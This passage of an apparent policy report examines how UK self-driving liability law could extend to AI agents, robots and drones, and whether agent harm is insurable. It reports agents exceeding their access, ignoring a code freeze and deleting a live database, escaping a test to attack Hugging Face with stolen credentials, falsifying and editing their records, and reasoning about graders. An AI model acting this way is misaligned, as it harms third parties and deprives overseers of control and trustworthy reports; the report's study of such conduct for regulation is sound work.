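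The model developer is a plausible choice because it has the most money, can retrain the model, and may hear about the same mistake from thousands of customers. But Anthropic could not know what Railway's backups were like or which passwords PocketOS had left within the agent's reach. Developers would also have to answer for every product that anyone built on their models, including ones they had never heard of.

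The agent builder is the better choice for the role of authorised self-driving entity. It decides which actions need confirmation, tests the whole product and can send out a correction, which is roughly what the 2024 Act expects of that entity. The deployer could then have duties like those of a no-user-in-charge operator. It would control the agent's access, keep a backup out of the agent's reach and respond when something went wrong. A model developer that sells a finished agent under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, would also be the entity. A business that connects a bare model to its own live systems would be both entity and operator.

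Holding the builder responsible has two weaknesses. Many agent builders are tiny, and a start-up with three employees may not have the "good financial standing" that the Act requires of a car company. The builder also depends on a model that its developer can change. If the developer replaces the model overnight, an agent that used to ask before deleting things may stop asking. The developer should therefore have to give the builder notice of changes and share its test results, whatever the liability terms in their contract.

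The vehicle scheme has no close equivalent to hosts such as Railway, because a road cannot block a car's turn until someone confirms it. A host can set its database to refuse any deletion until a person confirms the request by a separate route, and it can keep deleted data for a week. These measures work whichever agent makes the mistake, so a duty on hosts to provide them might prevent more harm than any rule about the agent itself.

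### Models that anyone can alter

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, retrain it and run it privately.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot be an authorised entity in the 2024 Act's sense, because the Act requires continuing responsibility and the developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw copies that other people are running. Responsibility would have to pass to whoever runs the model. If a hosting company offers an agent based on the model, it is the obvious entity. A dentist's surgery that runs the agent on its own computer would itself be responsible, possibly without realising it.

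The scheme still cannot reach some people, such as a hobbyist with no money or a criminal with no known address. They are like uninsured drivers, except that a regulator can find an uninsured car by its number plate. A compensation fund could help their victims, but somebody would have to pay for it.

The original developer could still be responsible for the decision to publish. Since it can never recall the weights, it is reasonable to expect the developer to test the model more before release than one it can switch off. If someone later removes the model's safeguards and causes harm, that person is more to blame, though developers know that people do this. Making developers liable for every altered copy would probably end open publication, which would also harm safety in some ways. For example, Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate the July attack.

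### Limits for a general-purpose tool

A car's authorisation will state where and in what conditions it may drive itself, such as on a motorway in daylight. Equivalent limits are not obvious for an agent that can write a web page, reorganise a company's files and answer its email.

The limits could instead depend on what the agent may access and whether anyone can undo what it does. An authorisation might let an agent change anything in a test system and read a live database, but not alter that database or send anything outside the company. A regulator could allow wider powers for a narrow task, such as applying security updates in a hospital, after testing the agent on that task alone. This is more manageable than deciding whether a general-purpose agent is safe. Most low-risk uses would need no authorisation.

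The limit must not be an instruction that the agent can disobey. Lemkin's freeze failed because it relied on the agent's obedience, whereas Replit's later separation of test and live databases does not. But sorting actions by their consequences is hard to automate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a system that used a language model to work out whether a software tool could, for example, spend money or delete things. In a simulation where a user had banned one kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered.

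Technical barriers can fail too, as OpenAI discovered. Unlike a self-driving car, a capable agent with a difficult task may in effect look for a way round the limits of what it is authorised to do. As agents become more capable, a regulator can rely less on their stated limits and needs to know more about how they behave when they reach them.

### What counts as careful and competent?

The government judges a self-driving car against a careful and competent driver, and driving examiners have long experience of recognising one. By contrast, nobody needs a licence to write software or manage a database. A court can hear experts on what a reasonable engineer would have done, but only after the damage, and engineers disagree about many things.

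A regulator could begin with a few behaviours that hardly any engineer would dispute. The agent should:

- keep to the access it was given;
- check before doing something it cannot undo;
- stop when told to;
- report truthfully what it has done;
- give up when it cannot do the task by permitted means.

The Replit agent failed on most of these. Agents' failure on the last one, which sounds trivial, contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. Some were impossible because the test's designers had made mistakes. A competent engineer given an impossible task complains to the person who set it. An examiner could check quite cheaply whether an agent does the same, by setting it an impossible task, leaving an improper shortcut available and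 recording what it does.

Testing an agent is difficult because it may behave differently during the test. METR found agents reasoning at length about how the test would be scored and whether the scorer would read their records. A driving test works partly because the car drives the same way whether or not an examiner is watching. Tests of agents would need to look like ordinary work, and the regulator would still need evidence from real use.

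Statistics from real use are scarce. There is no equivalent of crashes per million miles, since nobody counts how often human engineers delete the wrong database. A unit to replace miles would also be hard to choose, because one agent might complete 50 small tasks in the time another takes to finish a large one.

### Does an approval click shift the blame?

Many agents ask for permission before they act. If a user clicks "approve" and the agent deletes her company's records, the supplier will want to treat the decision as hers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents rely heavily on users to prevent harm by checking these requests, which may tire users until they ignore warnings or grant too many permissions.

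The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, which proves little in itself because most requests are harmless. Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers worked on a coding task, and at some point an obviously dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

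Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check its default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so real users may be more careful. But even if real users rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

People outside the software industry do better, but not by enough. Yan had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules, such as never allowing the agent to delete anything. Most of these rules required the agent to ask, and when it did, the group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions put to them. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the second group saw only the requests that its rules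 had let through. Some approvals were harmless, such as letting the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight. But participants in every group, including the one that stopped the fewest actions, reported a strong sense of control.

The approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that users' review of the agent's actions had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable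 preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

A click should therefore count against the user only if the request explained the effect in words she could understand and requests were rare enough for an ordinary person to read them. The supplier should have to prove both, since it designed the screen and holds the records. Suppliers can meet these conditions. When Anthropic's agent presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans, so people evidently read requests that are worth reading. An engineer who saw "this will permanently delete the live customer database" and approved it could fairly bear part of the loss.

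The right rule for users who switch the requests off is less clear. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code start in a mode that bypasses them. These users resemble a car owner who tampers with the software, but here the supplier provides the switch. The supplier should probably share the blame, as a carmaker would if it fitted a button to disable the emergency brakes.

The figures are also evidence against laws that require a human to approve everything an agent does. Such a rule would mostly provide someone to blame, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. If an automatic check does stop six times as many dangerous commands, the law should require the check and reserve human attention for a few large decisions.

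### Which of the agents did it?

A court hearing a claim by Hugging Face would not need to work out which of the 700 agents did the damage, because they all belonged to OpenAI. Identifying the agent would matter if the 700 had belonged to several companies.

METR's investigation gives an idea of how hard that would be. The agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, and had to use other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to do much of the reading. A small part of the relevant activity was missing. About 7% of the records that METR assessed were false in places, because agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications that it saw were small. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says where it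 thinks anything important is missing.

Even complete records would not always settle who caused a harm. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the next step would have been unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If the two had belonged to different companies, each company would have blamed the other's agent.

Ordinary business agents could create the same problem without hacking. Suppose a retailer's agent misreads a supplier's file and asks a haulage firm's agent to correct the delivery list. The haulage firm's agent passes the correction to a warehouse's agent, which cancels £90,000 of valid orders belonging to a small manufacturer. Each company's records show its agent responding sensibly to the message it received.

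The 2018 Act helps a little here, because an insurer must pay even if its car only partly caused the accident. A similar rule would let the manufacturer recover its whole loss from any of the three companies, which would then divide it among themselves. To avoid three sets of experts, they could split the loss equally unless one of them proved that its agent had behaved properly. Each company would then have a good reason to keep records, because it could not prove this without them.

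### Identifying agents and keeping records

Researchers have proposed the basic tools for this. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), considered identifiers showing which agent was acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents had done. Others have suggested extending the systems that let one website log in to another on a user's behalf, so that an agent would carry proof of who sent it and what it was allowed to do. The card networks' schemes for recognising shopping agents are an early commercial version.

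Identifiers work only for agents that use them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and an agent that has taken someone's password looks like that person. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and according to OpenAI, nobody connected it to OpenAI until 20 July. A compulsory identifier would probably not have revealed the connection sooner. It would help more with honest mistakes like the cancelled orders.

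Privacy is the strongest objection. Unlike a car's basic log, a coding agent's log can contain source code, passwords, customers' medical details and everything its user typed, including things she would not want her employer to read. This would make it an attractive target for thieves. An identifier that followed an agent across sites would also let companies track the person using it. Websites could also use the identifier to block smaller suppliers' agents.

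Cost is another problem. Anthropic's description of its users' work suggests dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At 200 a day, a single developer would produce as many entries in 25 days as the Law Commissions expected from a car in a year. Short entries would still be cheap to store, but reading them is expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A hotel that has lost £60,000 could not pay for anything like that.

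A two-level record would answer much of this. The long-term part would contain only the time, the agent's identifier, the system it acted on, the type of action and any human approval. The company would keep it for about as long as victims have to sue, as the Law Commissions recommended for cars. It would keep the full transcript for perhaps a few weeks, or longer if someone reported an incident. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That is too short for many civil claims, but quite long to store a transcript containing passwords. The record should come from a system that the agent cannot alter, since OpenAI's agents spent a good deal of effort trying to edit theirs.

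### Breaking in without meaning to

If a person had done what the agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have a straightforward case. In Britain, a person commits the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 by making a computer do something in order to gain access that he knows is unauthorised. Recklessness can be enough for the more serious offence of impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

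An agent cannot commit either offence. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack a practice target, and nothing published so far suggests that the staff knew during the attack that Hugging Face was being hit. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company's computers is guilty in the usual way, because the agent is a tool. The law has no offence for someone who carelessly causes a break-in.

Users of AI agents need the 2024 Act's immunity less than drivers do. A driver can be guilty of speeding without intending to speed, but an honest user whose agent enters somebody else's system without permission lacks the knowledge needed for guilt. She might be at risk of prosecution if she noticed and let the agent continue.

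It also means that the traffic infraction, the Act's main way of holding the company to account, would not work if Parliament simply copied it. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove what the imaginary driver knew. Knowledge is an essential part of the computer misuse offence, so on that assumption no agent could commit the equivalent.

Unlike a car, an agent often leaves a written record of its reasoning. During the attack, one agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", which would be close to a confession if a human intruder had written it. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have read it at the time, so it is not evidence of what the company knew. Some of the records are also unreliable.

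It would be simpler to define the infraction by what the agent did. If it got past a security barrier or used credentials without permission, the responsible company would face a regulatory sanction, whatever anyone knew or intended. The definition should cover only those two acts. It should not extend to breaches of a website's terms of use, which can forbid things as minor as reading a public page too often.

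### Reporting trouble and stopping the agent

OpenAI had warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what these findings meant. A duty like the 24-hour reporting rule for Britain's driverless pilot schemes would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the escapes some six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. It would also have forced somebody at the company to decide whether the escapes were important.

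METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, but California alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. A regulator with the 2024 Act's powers could demand the missing records and prosecute a company that withheld them, without first suing for public nuisance.

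The regulator can use those powers only if it knows whom to call. A public register could list each agent product, the company responsible for it and a contact who can be reached day or night. The register would cost little, and Hugging Face's engineers could have used it to call OpenAI as soon as anyone suspected the company.

The power to suspend would be useful but blunt. OpenAI chose to shut down its research model, and no customers depended on it. Suspending a popular coding agent could stop work at thousands of companies, some halfway through repairing something. As with cars, the regulator should be able to vary the permission instead, for example by stopping the agent from deleting anything or reaching the open internet while its supplier looks for the fault. Copies of an open-weight model would keep running unchanged unless the regulator could find the companies hosting them.

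## Would it work for robots, drones and other machines?

Robots and drones mostly cause injury and property damage, which the 2018 Act covers. Pure economic loss is therefore a much smaller obstacle for them than for agents that handle money or files. But Britain already has separate rules for aircraft, road vehicles, workplaces and consumer products, so what an injured person has to prove depends on the kind of machine that hurt her.

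| Machine | What the injured person must prove today | Is insurance compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | That it caused the harm | For commercial flights |
| Pavement delivery robot | Carelessness or a defect | Probably, if it counts as a motor vehicle |
| Warehouse or factory robot | Carelessness by the employer or the manufacturer, or a defect | For injuries to employees |
| Household robot | Carelessness or a defect | No |

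### Drones

In 1920, Parliament first gave people on the ground protection similar to that of the 2018 Act, by making aircraft owners pay for ground damage without proof of fault. Under the current rule, *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), the owner must pay for material loss or damage that an aircraft, or anything falling from it, causes to people or property on land or water. If a delivery drone drops a parcel through a greenhouse, the gardener can claim from the drone's owner without showing why the parcel fell. The owner can then recover the money from anyone else who was legally liable, such as the maker of a faulty rotor.

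The rule covers psychiatric as well as physical injury, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Psychiatric injury can be claimed*, which reports a claim by villagers who lived near a plane crash site. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) concluded that the rule will keep working for drones that fly themselves.

In some ways the 2018 Act is better for victims. If a victim was partly to blame, the Act reduces her compensation, whereas section 76 seems to remove her strict liability claim altogether, so she would have to prove negligence. Section 76 also makes the owner liable, not the insurer. Third-party insurance is compulsory for commercial operators but optional for hobbyists, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Insurance requirements for drones and other unmanned aircraft*. If a hobbyist's drone blinds someone, she has a strong claim, but the owner may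 be uninsured and unable to pay.

Even where insurance is compulsory, the minimum cover may be too low. For the lightest aircraft it is roughly £750,000, less than the value of the hypothetical motorcyclist's injury. The Department for Transport's *Insurance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) recorded concerns that the minimum was too low and found it unclear how the insurance regulation applied to drones. The government promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed. Four years later, the Law Commission was still recommending what a review of the insurance rules should cover, including insurers' access to data.

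Drone law differs most from the vehicle scheme in how it treats a person who can intervene. A drone flight counts as autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Anyone who can change the drone's course at any time is its remote pilot, and the Law Commission wants to keep that definition because it always identifies a responsible person. Under the 2024 Act, a person who could take the wheel at any time can still have immunity while the car drives itself.

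The aviation rule is reasonable when one person watches one drone. But regulators may eventually let a pilot oversee several at once, and the commission recommends that the law should then treat him as the pilot of them all. If he is overseeing 20 drones and one falls on a school, he could take the blame for a failure he had little chance of noticing, which would make him another example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

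When nobody can intervene, responsibility shifts towards the operator, much as it does for a driverless taxi. The commission recommends moving some of the pilot's duties to the operator but thinks it too early to allocate the rest. It does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term. The government has until May 2027 to respond in full. The scheme would benefit from also making a company responsible for the flying software, because an operator cannot correct a fault in a navigation system it bought from somebody else.

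Drones should also become easier to trace. According to the CAA, new rules from 1 January 2026 began to introduce Remote ID, which lets a drone broadcast its identity in flight.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

By the summer of 2026, companies were trying out delivery robots in Sheffield, Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol, Northampton and Cambridge, according to Highways Magazine. It is unclear whether the robots are legal. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, wrote in a 2025 letter (*Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*) that they probably count as motor vehicles if their makers intended them for use on roads, which in law include pavements. No court has tested this. An Act of 1835 also prohibits driving carriages on footways, and the pedestrians' charity Living Streets has asked ministers whether the ban applies to the robots (*Delivery robots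 on UK pavements*, 2026).

Ministers have not approved any of these operations. Lightwood (2026), in *Delivery Services*, acknowledged that current law does not give businesses enough certainty to invest, and promised a new category of low-speed vehicle when parliamentary time allows. The 2024 Act's driverless-use offence, once in force, could complicate the use of pavement robots if courts treat them as road vehicles.

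A recent accident in Estonia is a good test of the liability rules. On 26 October 2026, a robot run by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Starship blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the robot's sensors.

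If this happened in Sheffield, the passengers would have no claim against a bus driver who did the right thing. To win a negligence claim against the robot company, they would have to prove that a careful company would have found the problem with illuminated advertisements. Product liability might not help either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a defence to a producer that never supplied the product to anyone else, and a company that builds and runs its own robots may be able to use it.

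Under a rule modelled on the 2018 Act, the robot's insurer would pay the passengers. The passengers would only have to prove that the robot partly caused the accident, which would be easy because it crossed on red in front of their bus.

The regulatory half of the vehicle scheme would help too. The bus company alleged that the robot left the scene and said this might be an offence, though it is hard to see who committed it. Starship's data showed the robot waiting at the roadside for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A British regulator could demand that data, and could treat leaving the scene as an infraction by the company without finding a guilty human. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, but a regulator could have ordered this if the company had refused.

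Many complaints about delivery robots concern obstruction, which rarely leads to a claim. Living Streets describes a wheelchair user who cannot get past a robot and has no dropped kerb nearby. She has no injury to sue over, but the 2024 Act's power to order redress covers inconvenience, so a regulator with a similar power over pavement robots could order compensation for her. The regulator could base its standard of behaviour on the Highway Code's advice for mobility scooters, which should give pedestrians priority and stay below 4 mph on the pavement.

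Delivery robots would fit the vehicle scheme well because one company usually controls both the software and the fleet, but they do need an operator's licence and a public register. According to the charity Living Streets, Starship opened a hub in a Sheffield scout hut without telling the council, whose electoral manager found it by accident while checking the building as a polling station. *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (Business Matters, 2026) reports that the charity now wants an outright ban. Licensing would not satisfy people who think robots have no place on the pavement at all.

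### Robots at work

Suppose a warehouse robot swings round unexpectedly and crushes a worker's hand. Her employer must have at least £5 million of insurance against injuries to employees, and must report a serious injury to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The regulator can ban the use of a dangerous machine before it hurts anyone. The manufacturer had to meet machinery safety rules before selling the robot.

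The worker already has part of the protection that the 2018 Act gives a cyclist. If a manufacturer's carelessness caused a defect in equipment that her employer provided, the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 treats the employer as negligent. She can therefore sue her employer, which can then claim against the manufacturer.

But she still has to show that somebody was careless, or sue the manufacturer under product liability and prove a defect. Until 2013 she could often have relied on a breach of safety regulations alone, but Parliament largely abolished such claims. If her employer guarded the robot properly and the manufacturer tested it well, she may get only a modest state benefit for industrial injuries, provided her disability is serious enough.

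The 2018 Act would be easiest to extend to workplace machines, because employers must already insure against injuries to their employees. Parliament would only have to make the employer's insurer pay for injuries that a machine causes while operating by itself. The extension should also protect people who are not employees, such as a visiting lorry driver, since the compulsory policy does not have to cover them. A worker hit by an autonomous forklift would then have a better claim than one who trips over a pallet. Employers would object to this, but the 2018 Act already treats an injured cyclist differently depending on whether a human or a computer was driving.

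Workplace law deals less well with software updates. Machinery rules focus on the design at the time of sale, and an employer cannot realistically retest a robot's neural network every month. Extending the 2024 Act's continuing duty on the company behind the software to workplace robots would fill that gap. The EU's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, partly addresses the problem by requiring independent assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning.

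### A flooded flat

Household robots are the hardest case. They work out of sight, nobody has to register or insure them, and the police do not normally come when one breaks something. Their makers also want them to do almost any chore.

In a hypothetical example, a woman rings her robot from the train and asks it to run a bath and take the rubbish down. The robot turns on the taps and carries the rubbish to the bins, and the building's front door locks behind it. Her train is 40 minutes late. The bath overflows into the flat below and ruins the neighbour's piano.

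The neighbour could first sue the robot's owner. If she had left the taps running herself, he would probably win. But she asked a machine to do an ordinary chore that its maker advertised, which does not look careless. English law imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from land, but courts do not apply this rule to ordinary household water. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a basin and left the tap on, flooding the floors below, and the occupier was not liable. The owner's home insurance may cover her legal liability to neighbours, but it would not pay him if she is not liable.

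His claim against the manufacturer is stronger. A robot is a tangible product, so the 1987 Act probably applies, and people generally expect a robot not to go out with the bath running. The manufacturer might reply that the robot worked perfectly and that the mistake came from an AI model on a remote server, which it would say is a service and not a product. If that argument succeeds, he has to prove negligence.

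After paying to repair the ceiling, the landlord's insurer would want to claim from the manufacturer too. But a landlord's ceiling, like a courier's motorcycle, falls outside the 1987 Act, so the insurer must prove negligence even if the robot was plainly defective.

The table assumes that nobody can prove negligence or a defect, and that neither resident has insurance for her or his own belongings.

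| Loss | Amount | Who bears it today | Who bears it under a rule modelled on the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and wiring | £18,000 | Landlord's insurer | Robot's insurer |
| Neighbour's piano and furniture | £9,000 | Neighbour | Robot's insurer |
| Neighbour's hotel while the flat dries | £1,500 | Neighbour | Robot's insurer |
| Robot owner's carpet | £1,200 | Robot owner | Robot owner |

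The new rule would save the neighbour £10,500. The owner would still pay for her carpet, because the 2018 Act excludes property in the insured person's custody. The robot's insurer could then pursue the manufacturer, but it would have to prove negligence to recover the £18,000, as the landlord's insurer would today.

All this depends on the robot having an insurer. Cameras can check whether a passing car is insured, but there is no similar way to check a robot in someone's kitchen. The simplest answer would be to require manufacturers to arrange insurance for every robot they sell and to disable any robot whose cover lapses. A manufacturer could do this with a robot that needs its servers, but not with one that runs an open-weight model on its own computer.

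The rule would also need an equivalent of "driving itself", which might be hard to define. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid, with the option of having a remote employee guide it through chores it could not do alone. The company would be liable if an employee carelessly left the taps on and flooded a neighbour's home, but the neighbour might get nothing if the software did it, and he would have no way of knowing which was responsible. The robot's insurance policy should therefore cover both kinds of mistake, as a single motor policy covers both the human's driving and the car's.

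Authorisation would work poorly for household robots, because housework has no equivalent of the Highway Code and every home is different. Officials could still test a robot on a few serious hazards, such as running water, hot oil, medicines and lifting a frail person. They could allow a robot that failed the water test to fold laundry. Records would need limits too. The neighbour needs to know when the robot turned on the taps and left the flat, but doesn't need three years of video from inside someone's home.

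### One scheme or several?

Aviation is the best argument for leaving each sector to its own rules. The Law Commission found the existing framework for drones broadly fit for purpose, and the Civil Aviation Authority knows far more about the risks of falling aircraft than a general robot regulator would. Assessing a forklift also takes different skills from assessing a drone.

Pavement robots are the best argument against making rules sector by sector. They did not clearly belong to any sector, so companies put them on the streets before Parliament had decided how to classify them. Sector rules also give similar victims different rights. If a drone drops a parcel on a pedestrian, she only has to prove that it did so. If a pavement robot carrying the same parcel knocks her down, she has to prove carelessness or a defect. A robot travelling along a pavement, through an office lobby and into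 a flat might come under three sets of rules on one journey.

Parliament could use one compensation rule for all these machines and leave safety to the existing regulators. It has already separated compensation from safety regulation for cars. The difficulty is deciding which machines the rule should cover. A washing machine also runs without supervision, and burst hoses flood many flats. It would be odd to compensate a downstairs neighbour automatically when a robot floods his flat, but make him prove a defect when a washing machine does.

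A common rule could reasonably be limited to cases where a machine makes a mistake for which a person doing the same job would have been liable. The cyclist needed the 2018 Act because a computer had replaced a driver whom she could have sued for the same mistake. The household robot likewise replaced someone who would probably have been liable for leaving the taps on. The rule would not cover the washing machine's hose, because no person would have been doing its work. Courts would have to imagine a person doing the machine's job, as the 2024 Act already requires for traffic infractions, and they would find a careful driver or forklift operator much easier to imagine than a careful butler.

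## Can harm by AI agents be insured?

A rule that makes an insurer pay first is useless if no insurer will sell the policy. This is much more of a worry for AI agents than for cars, because agents lack most of what has made motor insurance a steady business.

### What makes cars insurable

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Losses should happen by chance. The insurer should be able to estimate how often they will happen and what they will cost. Losses should be mostly independent of one another, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium should be acceptable to both the insurer and the customer. Finally, customers should not cause losses deliberately or become careless because they are insured, which insurers call moral hazard.

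Motor insurance does well on all six, partly because the law requires drivers to buy it. If cover were optional, careful drivers would find the average premium poor value and drop out, and the premium would rise for the worse drivers who stayed. Insurers also have decades of claims records and can compare cars by their risk per mile. Crashes are independent of one another, except when ice causes many on the same morning. The Motor Insurers' Bureau covers most uninsured cases.

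Crashes by self-driving cars are a little less independent of one another than crashes by human drivers, because thousands of cars can share a software fault. But a fault like the one with the green arrows causes crashes one junction at a time, so the regulator has a chance to act before the whole fleet has crashed.

### Waymo's insurance claims

Self-driving cars are also building up a claims record. Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), studied 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to July 2024. They compared the number of liability claims with the number expected from human drivers. The benchmark for human drivers came from Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, according to Waymo (2024).

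| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo's cars also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

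Claims are a useful measure because they reflect what an insurer pays and give some indication of who was at fault. But insurers sometimes settle claims for harm their customer did not cause. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, called claims "not a perfect metric", though a very good one. There were also only two injury claims, so allowing for chance in that count alone, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

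Neither organisation behind the study is neutral, since Waymo wants passengers and regulators to trust its cars and Swiss Re has a commercial interest in insuring new kinds of vehicle. But their figures fit the independent crash research described earlier. An insurer could reasonably use them to set premiums for Waymo's cars in the cities where they drove, but would need to be more careful in London, where it has almost no claims data.

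### What would replace miles?

AI agents have no comparable record and no obvious unit to replace miles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing premiums on how much a business uses its agents, for example the number of requests they send to the underlying model. It is the most detailed plan for this market, but its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents.

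Usage is a better guide to risk than a company's turnover, but a request to tidy a live database carries much more risk than a request to draft a birthday message. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate losses from an agent's recorded behaviour, where it is deployed and what its customers stand to lose. For the hotel's booking system, an insurer might count only deletions from live records.

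Claims records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task a coding agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims involve a rather different product. They want insurers to rely more on technical tests, using ordinary tasks to estimate how often an agent fails and deliberate attacks to see how bad a failure could be. This is sensible, provided the agents don't recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

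### A million agents

The harder problem is that many agents can fail at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a £10,000 loss. The insurer should expect 1,000 losses a year, costing £10 million in total.

If the failures are independent, the total will hardly vary. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 31.6 losses, which comes to £316,000. If the agents share a fault that makes them all fail together, the average is still £10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and £10 billion in the other.

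The middle column below shows the case where the agents are divided equally among three models, and each model can fail as a whole, independently of the others.

| | Independent failures | Three models | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| Standard deviation | £316,000 | £182 million | £316 million |
| What a year looks like | £9.4 million to £10.6 million in 19 years out of 20 | Usually nothing, with a 0.3% chance of losing about £3.3 billion | Usually nothing, with a 0.1% chance of losing £10 billion |

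Using three models instead of one helps less than one might hope.

The shared fault makes the premium far higher. If the agents fail independently, the insurer needs about £1 million of capital on top of the expected £10 million to survive all but the worst year in 1,000. If investors want a return of 8% a year, that capital costs £80,000 a year, or 8p per agent. The premium is then about £10.08, before administration and profit. To be sure of covering the shared fault, the insurer needs nearly £10 billion of capital, which costs about £800 million a year. The premium rises to around £810, and few customers would pay that to insure against an average loss of £10.

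An insurer could charge much less if it didn't hold enough money to pay for a rare disaster. British solvency rules broadly require enough capital for the worst year in 200, and a disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year is rarer than that. A company that insured only AI agents whose main risk was such a disaster could therefore meet the main requirement with very little capital, look profitable for decades and then be unable to pay its customers when the disaster happened.

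Reinsurance would spread the loss. Shared equally among 20 reinsurers, a £10 billion loss is £500 million each, and a reinsurer can balance AI against unrelated risks such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Trout and colleagues think private markets could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. But reinsurers have long records of hurricanes and none of shared AI faults, and nobody knows whether the yearly chance of such a fault is 0.1% or 1%. At 1%, the average yearly cost is £100 million, and a premium based on 0.1% would cover only a tenth of that. A reinsurer might also cover the same model through a dozen insurers without realising it.

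Real agents fall between the extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply over 80% of business deployments, a worrying level of concentration. They also describe a security flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. However, researchers have found most such flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale, and many businesses keep a second developer's model in reserve. The same fault may also have different effects in different products. A model that starts confusing similar names could delete a hotel's records in one product but do no harm in another that summarises meetings.

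Limits on what agents can do also reduce the worst case. If a bank capped each of the million agents' total spending at £700, a shared fault could cost at most £700 million instead of £10 billion. Such limits make the risk easier to insure, even if nobody can work out how likely the fault is.

### Exclusions and new policies

Most insurance for AI agents today is unintended. A company's general liability or professional policy may cover harm by its agent because whoever wrote the policy never thought about agents. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent" in this way in March 2026. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

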